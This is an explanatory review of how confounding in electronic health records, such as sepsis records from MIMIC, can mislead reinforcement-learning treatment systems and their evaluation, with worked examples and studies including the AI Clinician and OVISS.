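# Learning from biased clinical records: how practitioners' decisions and biased evaluation mislead medical AI

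## How treatment records become training data

An electronic health record is the file a hospital keeps on a patient's care: test results, vital signs, drug orders, doses, diagnoses, notes and whether the patient survived. Hospitals create these files to run their wards and bill for care. Researchers also use them in bulk to train AI systems, some of which predict what will happen to a patient while others recommend a treatment. Recommending is harder because it requires an estimate of what would have happened under different care. A record shows only the care the patient received, which a clinician chose for reasons that may not be recorded. If those reasons are also related to the outcome, a system can wrongly attribute their influence to the treatment. Worse, testing the system on the same records can repeat the error and make the system appear sound.

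### What the records hold

Many studies in this field use MIMIC, a family of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III appeared in 2015 with data on more than 40,000 patients. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers admissions from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its contents table by table. The database has grown since then, and *M3*, an article on querying it with language models, gives its size as about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays.

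A doctor's prescription and the dose a patient receives are recorded separately and can differ. The hospital introduced barcode scanning of each dose between 2014 and 2016, so for earlier patients on ordinary wards, researchers often have the order but no record that the drug was given. Intensive care has its own system, which logs the start time, end time, rate and amount of each infusion. The observation that prompted the infusion may appear in the discharge summary or not be recorded at all. Diagnoses come from professional coders, who read the signed notes and assign up to 39 billing codes per stay. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of those codes, since the billing department has little reason to rank them by importance. Death records come mostly from the hospital's own files, and the Massachusetts state registry adds deaths that happen elsewhere. The database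 stops tracking deaths one year after a patient's last discharge.

Even laboratory results depend on someone's decision to order the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. Of the 174 tests that improved predictions of survival, the time of the order was more predictive than the result for 118. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, which helps explain why patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 a.m. had lower three-year survival (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. (91.4%).

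Agniel and colleagues do not regard this as noise. A doctor's worry is real information that helps a model predict survival. But moving a blood draw to the afternoon would not help a patient live longer, so a pattern can be excellent for prediction and still be useless, or dangerous, as a guide to what to do.

Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Among 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that the severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Selecting only patients with "enough" data therefore favours the sick. Such patterns can also be mistaken for biology. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in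 critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, when at least part of it came from staff sampling sicker patients more often. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study that trains AI on cancer patients' test results, lists tests being ordered because clinicians suspect a problem among the main biases in its data.

### Sepsis care

Researchers often use sepsis to test AI that recommends treatment. Sepsis is currently defined as life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's badly regulated response to an infection (Sainaghi, Rizzi and colleagues, 2026). *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* estimates that in 2021, a pandemic year, there were 166 million sepsis cases and 21.4 million sepsis deaths, or 31.5% of all deaths worldwide.

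The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) is the standard guidance. Under it, doctors should give antibiotics at once, ideally within an hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis. If the organs are short of blood, doctors give at least 30 millilitres of salt solution per kilogram of body weight through a drip over the first three hours. If blood pressure stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by tightening the blood vessels, and aim for a mean pressure of about 65 mm Hg.

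The evidence behind much of this is weak. SCCM rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the volume of fluid and very low for giving fluids before vasopressors. If a patient still has too little blood flow after the initial fluid, the guideline panel accepts giving further fluid either generously or sparingly. Two competent doctors can therefore treat the same patient differently. This makes sepsis attractive for machine learning, because there is room to improve on current practice and the records contain some variety to learn from.

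It also means that treatment depends heavily on judgment at the bedside. SCCM allows doctors to start vasopressors immediately in unstable shock, and tells them to recognise it by physical examination, looking for mottled skin, an ashen look, confusion and a racing heart. The database will include the heart rate, but the patient's appearance is much less likely to reach the software in usable form, even though it affects the treatment and helps predict who will die.

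Even which patients are counted as having sepsis depends on clinicians' decisions. No single test rules sepsis in or out, so researchers identify it in a database using a rule, usually one based on what clinicians did. A patient counts as having a suspected infection if someone took a culture and then gave antibiotics within 72 hours, or gave antibiotics and then took a culture within 24 hours. This rule misses patients whose infection nobody suspected. *Early Fresh Frozen Plasma Transfusion* applied it to MIMIC-III, and *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* applied it to patients from 2024 and 2025.

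### Treatment as a learning problem

To train a system on these records, researchers describe them in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) did this for sepsis in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III. They divided each stay into four-hour bins. The *state* is the summary of the patient's condition that the software receives for each bin, which in this study drew on 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment chosen. They sorted fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five, which makes 25 possible actions. The *reward* is the number that scores the outcome. They set it to zero until the last bin, then to plus 100 if the patient survived or minus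 100 if the patient died.

A *treatment policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The pattern in doctors' choices is loosely a policy too, called the *clinicians' policy* ("behaviour policy" in technical papers). *Offline reinforcement learning* searches the stored records for a policy with a higher expected total reward, without trying anything on a patient. *Off-policy evaluation* then estimates how the new policy would perform, using records produced under the clinicians' policy. It has several forms, each with its own formula.

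The choice of state can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, with the same data and algorithm, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Reinforcement learning became well known for its success in games. In *Reinforcement learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Johansson (2019) explains that games were easier because the software could see everything relevant to a good move and could try any policy in simulation and observe the result. Neither is possible with hospital records. Johansson concludes that learning a policy from these records is at least as hard as estimating a treatment's effect from them, a problem epidemiologists have worked on for decades.

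### Three conditions

The main obstacle is the *confounder*, anything that affects both the treatment chosen and the outcome. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the example of fluids in sepsis. The sickest patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often, so a naive analysis associates early fluids with death. This is called *confounding by indication*, because the patient's condition is the reason for the treatment.

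Epidemiologists have identified three conditions under which an analyst can overcome this problem, and the standard source for them is Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Here $A$ is the treatment a patient got, $L$ is the set of facts recorded about the patient before treatment, $Y$ is the outcome, and $Y^a$ is the outcome the patient would have had under treatment $a$.

*Consistency* requires that $Y = Y^a$ for every patient who got treatment $a$. It fails when one label covers several different treatments. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* gives the example of a drug with varying start times, doses and durations, all recorded as "treated". There is then no single effect to estimate. The sepsis setup above runs some risk of this, since its top vasopressor level covers doses from fairly high to enormous.

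*No unrecorded confounding* requires that $Y^a$ be independent of $A$ given $L$. Among patients with the same recorded facts, whether a patient got the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. A randomised trial aims for this by assigning treatment at random. With records, it depends on whether $L$ includes everything that both influenced the doctors' decisions and bears on the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistic can establish that a database contains all the confounders, so the claim has to rest on clinical knowledge.

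*Overlap* requires that $P(A=a \mid L=l) > 0$ for every kind of patient $l$ in the comparison, meaning that similar patients sometimes received each treatment. An analyst can look for this in the data. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their sepsis patients, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest ones. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data had no examples of what happens to such patients untreated, so the algorithm estimated that the untried option might be better. Many offline methods published since then penalise treatments that are rare in the data, which guards against this failure but not against a missing confounder.

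According to Johansson, when treatment involves a series of decisions, the confounding and overlap conditions must hold at each one, given everything that has happened to the patient so far. A doctor who has seen one drug fail will choose differently next time, so the patient's history itself becomes a confounder.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 500 with mild disease and 500 with severe disease. The doctors treat 100 of the mild patients and 400 of the severe ones. The treatment cuts the death rate from 10% to 5% among mild patients and from 50% to 40% among severe ones.

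| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All treated | 500 | 165 | 33% |
| All untreated | 500 | 90 | 18% |

The last two rows misleadingly make the treatment look harmful. Treated patients died almost twice as often as untreated ones because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

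An AI trained on these records without the column for severity learns the policy "never treat", because 33% of treated patients died, compared with 18% of untreated patients. To test that policy before the hospital uses it, an analyst looks up the patients in the same records whose care happened to match it, which are the 500 untreated patients. Their death rate was 18%, while the hospital's overall rate under its doctors was 25.5% (255 deaths), so the policy appears to save 75 lives per 1,000 patients.

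The true figure comes from working out the death rate within each severity group and then averaging over the groups in the proportions in which they occur among all patients:

$$P(\text{death if everyone gets } a) = \sum_{l} P(\text{death} \mid A=a, L=l)\,P(L=l)$$

For "never treat" this gives a death rate of 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5, or 30%. That policy was predicted to save 75 lives, but it would lead to 45 more deaths than under the doctors. Treating everybody gives 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 22.5%, which is 30 fewer deaths than under the doctors. So the records contained a way to improve on current practice, but the AI recommended treating nobody.

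The test offered no protection because the same omission corrupted both the learning and the test. Holding back some of the patients for testing would not have helped, because the same doctors treated them by the same habits. More data, even from a million patients, would have made the estimate of 18% very precise without correcting it.

*Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) uses a textbook case from real medicine, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. One treatment had the better recovery rate for both small and large stones, but looked worse overall because doctors used it more for large stones. An ordinary reinforcement learning method that is not given the stone size picks the inferior treatment.

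Unlike the invented database, real ones include blood pressure, laboratory values and organ failure scores, which reveal a good deal about severity. An analyst who adjusts for them may remove much of the bias, and the dispute is about what remains. Nobody in it proposes discarding the records, and Gottesman and colleagues, despite their warnings, call it unethical to leave such data unused.

Some researchers think that records of many thousands of varied decisions can be used to find better treatments than current practice. The team behind the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, set out to show this. Sceptics think the records mislead by default, because software trained on them learns doctors' habits and patients' severity and attributes the effects of both to the treatment. Others, many of them epidemiologists, think records can answer some questions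 if the analyst first specifies the randomised trial that would answer the question (the *target trial*) and then imitates it as closely as the data allow.

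## The case for learning better treatment from past decisions

Septic shock is the form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low even after fluids. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and can add a second one, vasopressin, if that is not enough. They disagree on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at five California hospitals typically added vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.14 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), compared with 0.6 at 18 Pennsylvania hospitals. The Pennsylvania patients needed more organ support, which may explain some of the gap.

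Practice varies even within a single hospital that has a written rule. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, followed 155 patients in an intensive care unit whose protocol called for vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Doctors followed the protocol for 63% of patients. Of these patients, 31% died in hospital, compared with 53% of the rest. De Nadal warns that confounding by indication could account for the difference.

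Researchers who want to learn treatment policies from records see this variation as an opportunity. If similar patients get different care and some do better, researchers can use the records to compare outcomes without setting up a trial.

Proponents argue that trials alone will never fill the gap. Kalimouttou and colleagues point out that no randomised trial has established at what dose of norepinephrine to start vasopressin or how to wean patients off it, and that even a trial with three or four groups may miss most of the possible approaches. Choosing among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours allows more than $10^{25}$ courses of treatment in a patient's first three days. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2024) add in *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* that doctors can ethically try an unproven treatment only on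 a small group, and that small trials in different kinds of patients often disagree.

Records also cover more cases than any doctor sees. The developers of the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis system, emphasized this advantage. They tested it on 79,073 intensive care stays, and a doctor who took on one new sepsis patient every day would need more than 200 years to see as many.

Gottesman and colleagues, whose warnings about such systems appear above, also make a forceful moral argument for learning from past decisions. They call critical care records "a gold mine of information" and compare dismissing them to telling a clinician to learn nothing from colleagues. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers co-wrote their paper. They want software to work out which of doctors' past decisions were best, and so help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". They do not expect it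 to find a wonderful treatment that no doctor ever tried.

### How a policy could beat the doctors it learned from

No set of records covers more than a tiny fraction of those $10^{25}$ courses, so the case for learning from them depends on combining parts of different patients' care. An invented example shows how this works.

Suppose doctors at hospital A begin with vasopressors, which leaves 80% of patients stable after four hours. Hospital B begins with more fluid, which leaves 50% stable. Hospital A then keeps giving its stable patients fluid, and 85% of them survive. Hospital B cuts the fluid back, and 95% of its stable patients survive. Of the unstable patients, 60% survive at either place. Overall survival is

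$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 80\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 77.5\%$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm works backwards. It finds that cutting fluid is the better choice for a stable patient, gives the stable state a value of 95%, and only then compares the two opening moves. The policy it arrives at is to begin as hospital A does and continue as hospital B does:

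$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 88\%$$

No patient in the records received this combination, but every step of it appears there many times. By combining recorded steps in new ways, software could in principle outperform all the doctors whose decisions it studied.

The calculation works only if "stable" means the same thing at both hospitals, which depends on how well the state summarises the patient. If the patients who stabilised on fluid alone were less ill to begin with, their 95% survival would not carry over to hospital A's patients, and the 88% estimate would be wrong.

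### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London, remains the best-known attempt to learn better treatment from real patients' records. The team trained it on 17,083 sepsis admissions to five intensive care units in Boston, taken from the MIMIC-III database, and tested it separately on 79,073 stays in 128 intensive care units across the United States. The team excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors. Those doctors had probably judged further treatment futile, and the software might otherwise have learned from decisions that were no longer meant to save a life.

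For each patient, the team used up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour bins with 48 variables each. A clustering algorithm sorted the training patients' bins into 750 states with similar measurements, and death and discharge were two additional states. The actions were the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses described earlier. The reward was again plus or minus 100, positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

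The team then modeled how patients move between states. It counted how often patients in state $s$ who received action $a$ were in state $s'$ four hours later, and turned the counts into probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$. It discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the system to treatments that doctors used fairly often. This gave some protection against the failure Gottesman and colleagues encountered with untried treatments.

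The value of an action is then the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to, assuming the best choices from there on:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$, and $\gamma$, which the team set at 0.99, is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. To solve the equation, the software started with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to the action that looked best given those values, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing. The final policy chooses the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

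The team built 500 versions of the system, each from a different random selection and clustering of the patients. It evaluated them with *importance sampling*, a form of off-policy evaluation that reweights past patients by how well their care matches the new policy. If the policy always picked the recommended action, a patient's weight would fall to zero the first time the doctor did something else. The team therefore evaluated a softened policy, which picks the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the alternatives. It compared the versions by a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and tested the best one on the second database.

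On a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, the clinicians' policy scored a median of 56.9 and the AI Clinician 84.5. These scores are hard to take literally, because a patient who survives a full 72 hours of decisions earns only about 84 points after discounting, so a score of 84.5 would mean almost no deaths. Critics soon questioned the evaluation method.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and its recommendations would have raised that to 30%. When doctors gave a different vasopressor dose from the one it recommended, theirs was lower in three cases out of four.

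The team also compared the dose each patient received with the dose the system would have recommended, a simpler analysis that drew much of the attention. Deaths were lowest where the two matched and rose steadily as the gap widened in either direction, for both fluids and vasopressors. This is weaker support for the system than it looks. Doctors' vasopressor doses matched the advice 58% of the time, but patients were on these drugs only 17% of the time, so most of the matches must have been periods when the doctor gave none, presumably to patients who were less ill. Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve for a policy of random doses.

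The developers asked for trials rather than presenting the system as ready for use. They argued that cutting sepsis deaths by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year. A randomised trial, appraised in *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026), has since compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with more generous fluids.

### When to start vasopressin

Work since 2018 has responded to some of the criticism, and OVISS, the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, is the most careful example of the argument so far. Its question is much narrower than the AI Clinician's. It covers only whether a doctor should start vasopressin in a given hour for a patient in septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. OVISS therefore has two actions instead of 25, and it uses one-hour time bins instead of four-hour ones.

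The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients treated at the five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. To test the rule, they held back another 628 patients from those hospitals and used three outside databases with 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals, including MIMIC-IV and the Pennsylvania group. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the software received 14 changing measurements along with fixed facts such as age and earlier illnesses. The reward combined death in hospital with four signs of short-term progress: blood pressure, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen.

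In the outside databases the learned rule would have used vasopressin far more freely than doctors did.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who get it | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

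The two columns describe different groups of patients, because the rule recommends vasopressin for thousands who never received it. The largest change is therefore in who gets the drug, and the one-hour difference in timing is small by comparison. Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and the doctor gave it, the recommended and actual starting hours matched for only 14%.

Importance sampling favoured the rule in the validation data as a whole, but the estimate for the 628 held-back California patients was too uncertain to show whether the rule was better. The headline result came from a second method. For each hour, the researchers noted whether the doctor had done what the rule recommended, and compared deaths between matching and non-matching care. The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower with matching care (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to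 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were 53% lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator were no different.

### What the researchers did about confounding

A raw comparison of this kind would have the same problem as the AI Clinician, so Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the data. They estimated each patient's chance of getting the treatment they received, given their recorded condition, and counted unusual decisions more heavily. If very sick patients had only a one in five chance of going without vasopressin, each one who went without it would count five times. In the weighted data, recorded severity no longer predicts treatment, but unrecorded severity still can.

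Three further checks addressed what might be missing. One was the E-value, the smallest association that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and death to explain the result away. It was 1.46, so a factor missing from the adjustment would be enough if it raised both the chance of matching care and the risk of death by about 46%, or if it were equally strong in the opposite direction, with matching care going to patients less likely to die. The database did not record the source of infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess, and such a factor could plausibly be that strong.

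Another check added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit. In the Pennsylvania data, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which just includes no effect.

The last check looked for associations that ought not to exist. The researchers tested whether matching care predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and found no clear sign that it did. This test can expose some errors in the analysis, but it is little help in detecting confounding by indication. A patient's severity affects whether they die but not whether the hour is odd or even, so the test would find no association however badly severity had distorted the main result. The researchers also tested a blanket rule of starting vasopressin two hours into shock, which showed no association with mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). They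 found this reassuring, but it also casts a little doubt on the main finding, because a rule that gives the drug early to everyone is fairly similar to one that gives it early to 87%. If early vasopressin saves lives, one might expect the blanket rule to show some benefit too, unless the benefit depends heavily on choosing the right patients and the right hour.

The result also depended on design choices. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that it lost statistical significance when they used two-hour bins, weighted every part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. They also say that confounding may have obscured the true effect, that early vasopressin may partly be a sign of more watchful doctors, and that randomised trials would be needed before bedside use.

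### Why the size of the benefit surprises clinicians

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC's of AI*, use OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies. They praise its outside validation and open reporting, but find the benefit larger than they would have expected. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. About 41% of patients in the three outside databases died. At that death rate, a relative risk of 0.95 would mean about two fewer deaths per 100 patients, if the effect is real, and the OVISS odds ratio would mean roughly five fewer.

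The two numbers measure different things, so supporters can still argue their case. Most of the trials tested whether to use vasopressin, and a drug that does little on average could still help if doctors gave it to the right people at the right time. Murray and colleagues accept this, and note that an earlier trial found a possible benefit in less severe shock. In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026) go further. They consider it promising on physiological grounds, though still "investigational", to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is about 0.2 µg/kg/min. *Septischer Schock* (2026), in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, reports that a randomised trial comparing earlier with later vasopressin has since found no reduction in deaths.

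Murray and colleagues also question the reward. The software lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a fall in norepinephrine dose, so a run of small hourly gains could outweigh a death. Trials have shown that vasopressin lowers the amount of norepinephrine patients need, so this reward favours starting it whether or not patients live longer. That would help explain why the rule recommends the drug for almost everyone, but not why mortality was lower when care matched the rule, because the researchers measured mortality separately.

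It is also unclear how much the rule improves on simply starting earlier. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with simple rules, which did worse than the doctors, but those rules started late, for example only once norepinephrine passed 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer comparison.

### Later claims for sepsis and heart disease

Choi and colleagues returned to the AI Clinician's problem with a neural network that assesses each patient individually instead of grouping patients into 750 clusters. They trained it 500 times on 16,744 admissions from MIMIC-III. On patients it had not seen, the estimated survival rate averaged 84.3%, against 76.5% for patients overall. The best version's estimate was 10 percentage points above the overall rate, and the best result in a second database was 9.8 points above. Like the AI Clinician, the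 network recommended using vasopressors more often. However, the estimate is the survival rate of patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended dose, with no adjustment for how ill they were. The same method made "never treat" seem to save lives in the worked example. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not the survival rate a clinical trial would find.

Other groups have applied the approach outside intensive care. In *Personalized decision making for coronary artery disease treatment using offline reinforcement learning*, Ghasemi, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) used it on data from 41,328 patients with narrowed heart arteries, where the decision is how best to restore blood flow. They too argue that trials show what works for a population, so doctors have to guess what will work for an individual. For cholesterol treatment, *Optimizing long term disease prevention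 with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a score of 93 for a learned policy against 68 for clinicians, and a 6% lower cardiovascular risk where clinicians' decisions agreed with the policy.

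## The case that records teach doctors' habits instead of treatment effects

Software can fit hospital records accurately and still give dangerous advice, because much of what it fits is doctors' behaviour. People who doubt that software can learn how to treat patients from these records often cite a 1990s project on pneumonia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

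Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5. The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules a person can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

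The rule was true of the data. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of patients overall. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

With the notation used earlier, and $Y=1$ for death, the risk that such a model learns is

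$$P(Y=1 \mid L=l) = \sum_a P(Y=1 \mid A=a, L=l)\,P(A=a \mid L=l)$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the death rate under a treatment by the clinicians' policy, meaning how often doctors choose that treatment for such a patient. The model learns only the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that intensive care cuts asthmatics' risk of death from 25% to 5%, and that doctors give it to 95% of them. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 6%. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, the model will rank asthmatics among the safer ones. If a hospital sent them home because of this ranking, 25% of them would die. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because 6% is the correct death rate in those records.

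This mistake differs from the one in the worked example about mild and severe disease, where the database lacked the doctors' reason for treating. Here the data include the reason, asthma, but the model has no information about the treatment that follows from it. Recording the treatment would not be a simple fix, because a hospital would use the model before anyone had decided how to treat the patient.

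No asthmatic came to harm, because the researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried because nobody could read a neural network to see what else it had learned. Perhaps, for example, pregnant women also got especially aggressive care, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single number.

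The claim that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern is an inference. Caruana and colleagues were certain of it in 2015, but Caruana wrote "probably" in slides two years later.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, to see whether a model could be both accurate and readable. Theirs gives each risk factor its own curve and adds the results:

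$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ a baseline, $f_j$ the curve for factor $x_j$, and $f_{ij}$ an extra term for a few pairs of factors that matter in combination. Anyone can plot a curve and see whether it makes sense. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843). It too linked asthma to a lower risk of death, but an expert could delete or redraw that effect.

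It also exposed patterns that researchers on the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen test, which checks kidney function, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look well.

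A readable model makes such problems easier to find, but it doesn't show how to correct them. An expert who knows that asthma raises the risk still has to guess by how much, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care and, as Caruana points out, collecting the missing data would be unethical. The expert also has to know that the pattern is wrong. Doctors already knew about asthma, but Caruana and colleagues could only call for further investigation of chest pain. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find better treatment than current practice. When software makes a recommendation that surprises doctors, it may have found something new or picked up one of their habits, and medical knowledge is least useful for telling which in the cases where a discovery would be most valuable.

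### Two failures in sepsis

The asthma model only predicted risk, but Gottesman and colleagues found problems in software that chose treatments. In one case, described earlier, the algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients, because almost none of them had gone untreated.

These algorithms are likely to make that error because they pick the action with the highest estimated value. An estimate based on almost no patients could be far too low or far too high, and picking the highest favours those that are too high. Software that generalises from one patient to another may make the error worse by applying results from milder cases, who often do well without the drugs, to sicker patients. The more firmly doctors agree that a treatment is necessary, the less often they withhold it, so their records contain less evidence of what happens without it.

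The other failure came from giving the software too few options. Gottesman and colleagues had the software decide only when to intubate (put a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can take over breathing). This single decision should be easier to learn than 25 combinations of doses, but the software recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When they retrained it with fluids and vasopressors as additional options, the overuse disappeared.

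Both cases are brief illustrations without figures, so it is hard to judge how large the errors were. The intubation result is still relevant to OVISS, the vasopressin study. Its software could only start the drug or wait, and it recommended the drug for far more patients than doctors did. Some of the additional patients may have needed more treatment of another kind, such as extra fluid. Murray and colleagues' explanation is that the reward favoured the drug. That could also have led to the extra recommendations, and both explanations could be true. Retraining the software with a wider choice of treatments would help to distinguish between them.

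Newer software can still go wrong in this way. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two recent systems on MIMIC-III by altering patients' measurements and tracking the recommended dose. One system recommended less vasopressor as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a danger sign and guidelines call for more support. Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when software copies harmful patterns. Their example is doctors withdrawing treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, which can look in the data like a policy of giving very sick people less. To avoid the same problem, the AI Clinician's team excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors.

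The other system had several safeguards, including a penalty on treatments that are rare in the data, and its doses changed in the expected direction. This is encouraging, but the test can only catch advice that contradicts the guidelines. It would miss a bad habit that is also in the guidelines, and it might reject advice that improves on them.

### Doctors' suspicions in the data

Agniel and colleagues' study of laboratory tests gives an idea of how much software could learn from doctors' behaviour alone. For each patient and type of test, they picked one test at random from a single year. They predicted three-year survival from the test's result and, separately, from its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type, if there was one. Both predictions also took account of age, sex and race. Timing was more often the better predictor.

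The time between tests was often especially informative about survival. Among patients with a normal white-cell count less than a day after a previous count, 78.9% survived, compared with 95.3% of patients with an abnormally high count who had gone at least a year without the test. Doctors rarely repeat the test within a day unless they think the patient is ill. For 22 of the tests, however, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive than those who did not.

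Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models that each used one type of test. Their results show that timing carries a lot of information, but a model with a patient's full record might depend on it much less.

Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber also worked on a later study, of models closer to those hospitals use. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The networks received basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two blood tests for heart damage and an aspirin, but no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers compared the networks' AUC with published results for models that used full records.

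| Outcome predicted | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Prolonged stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

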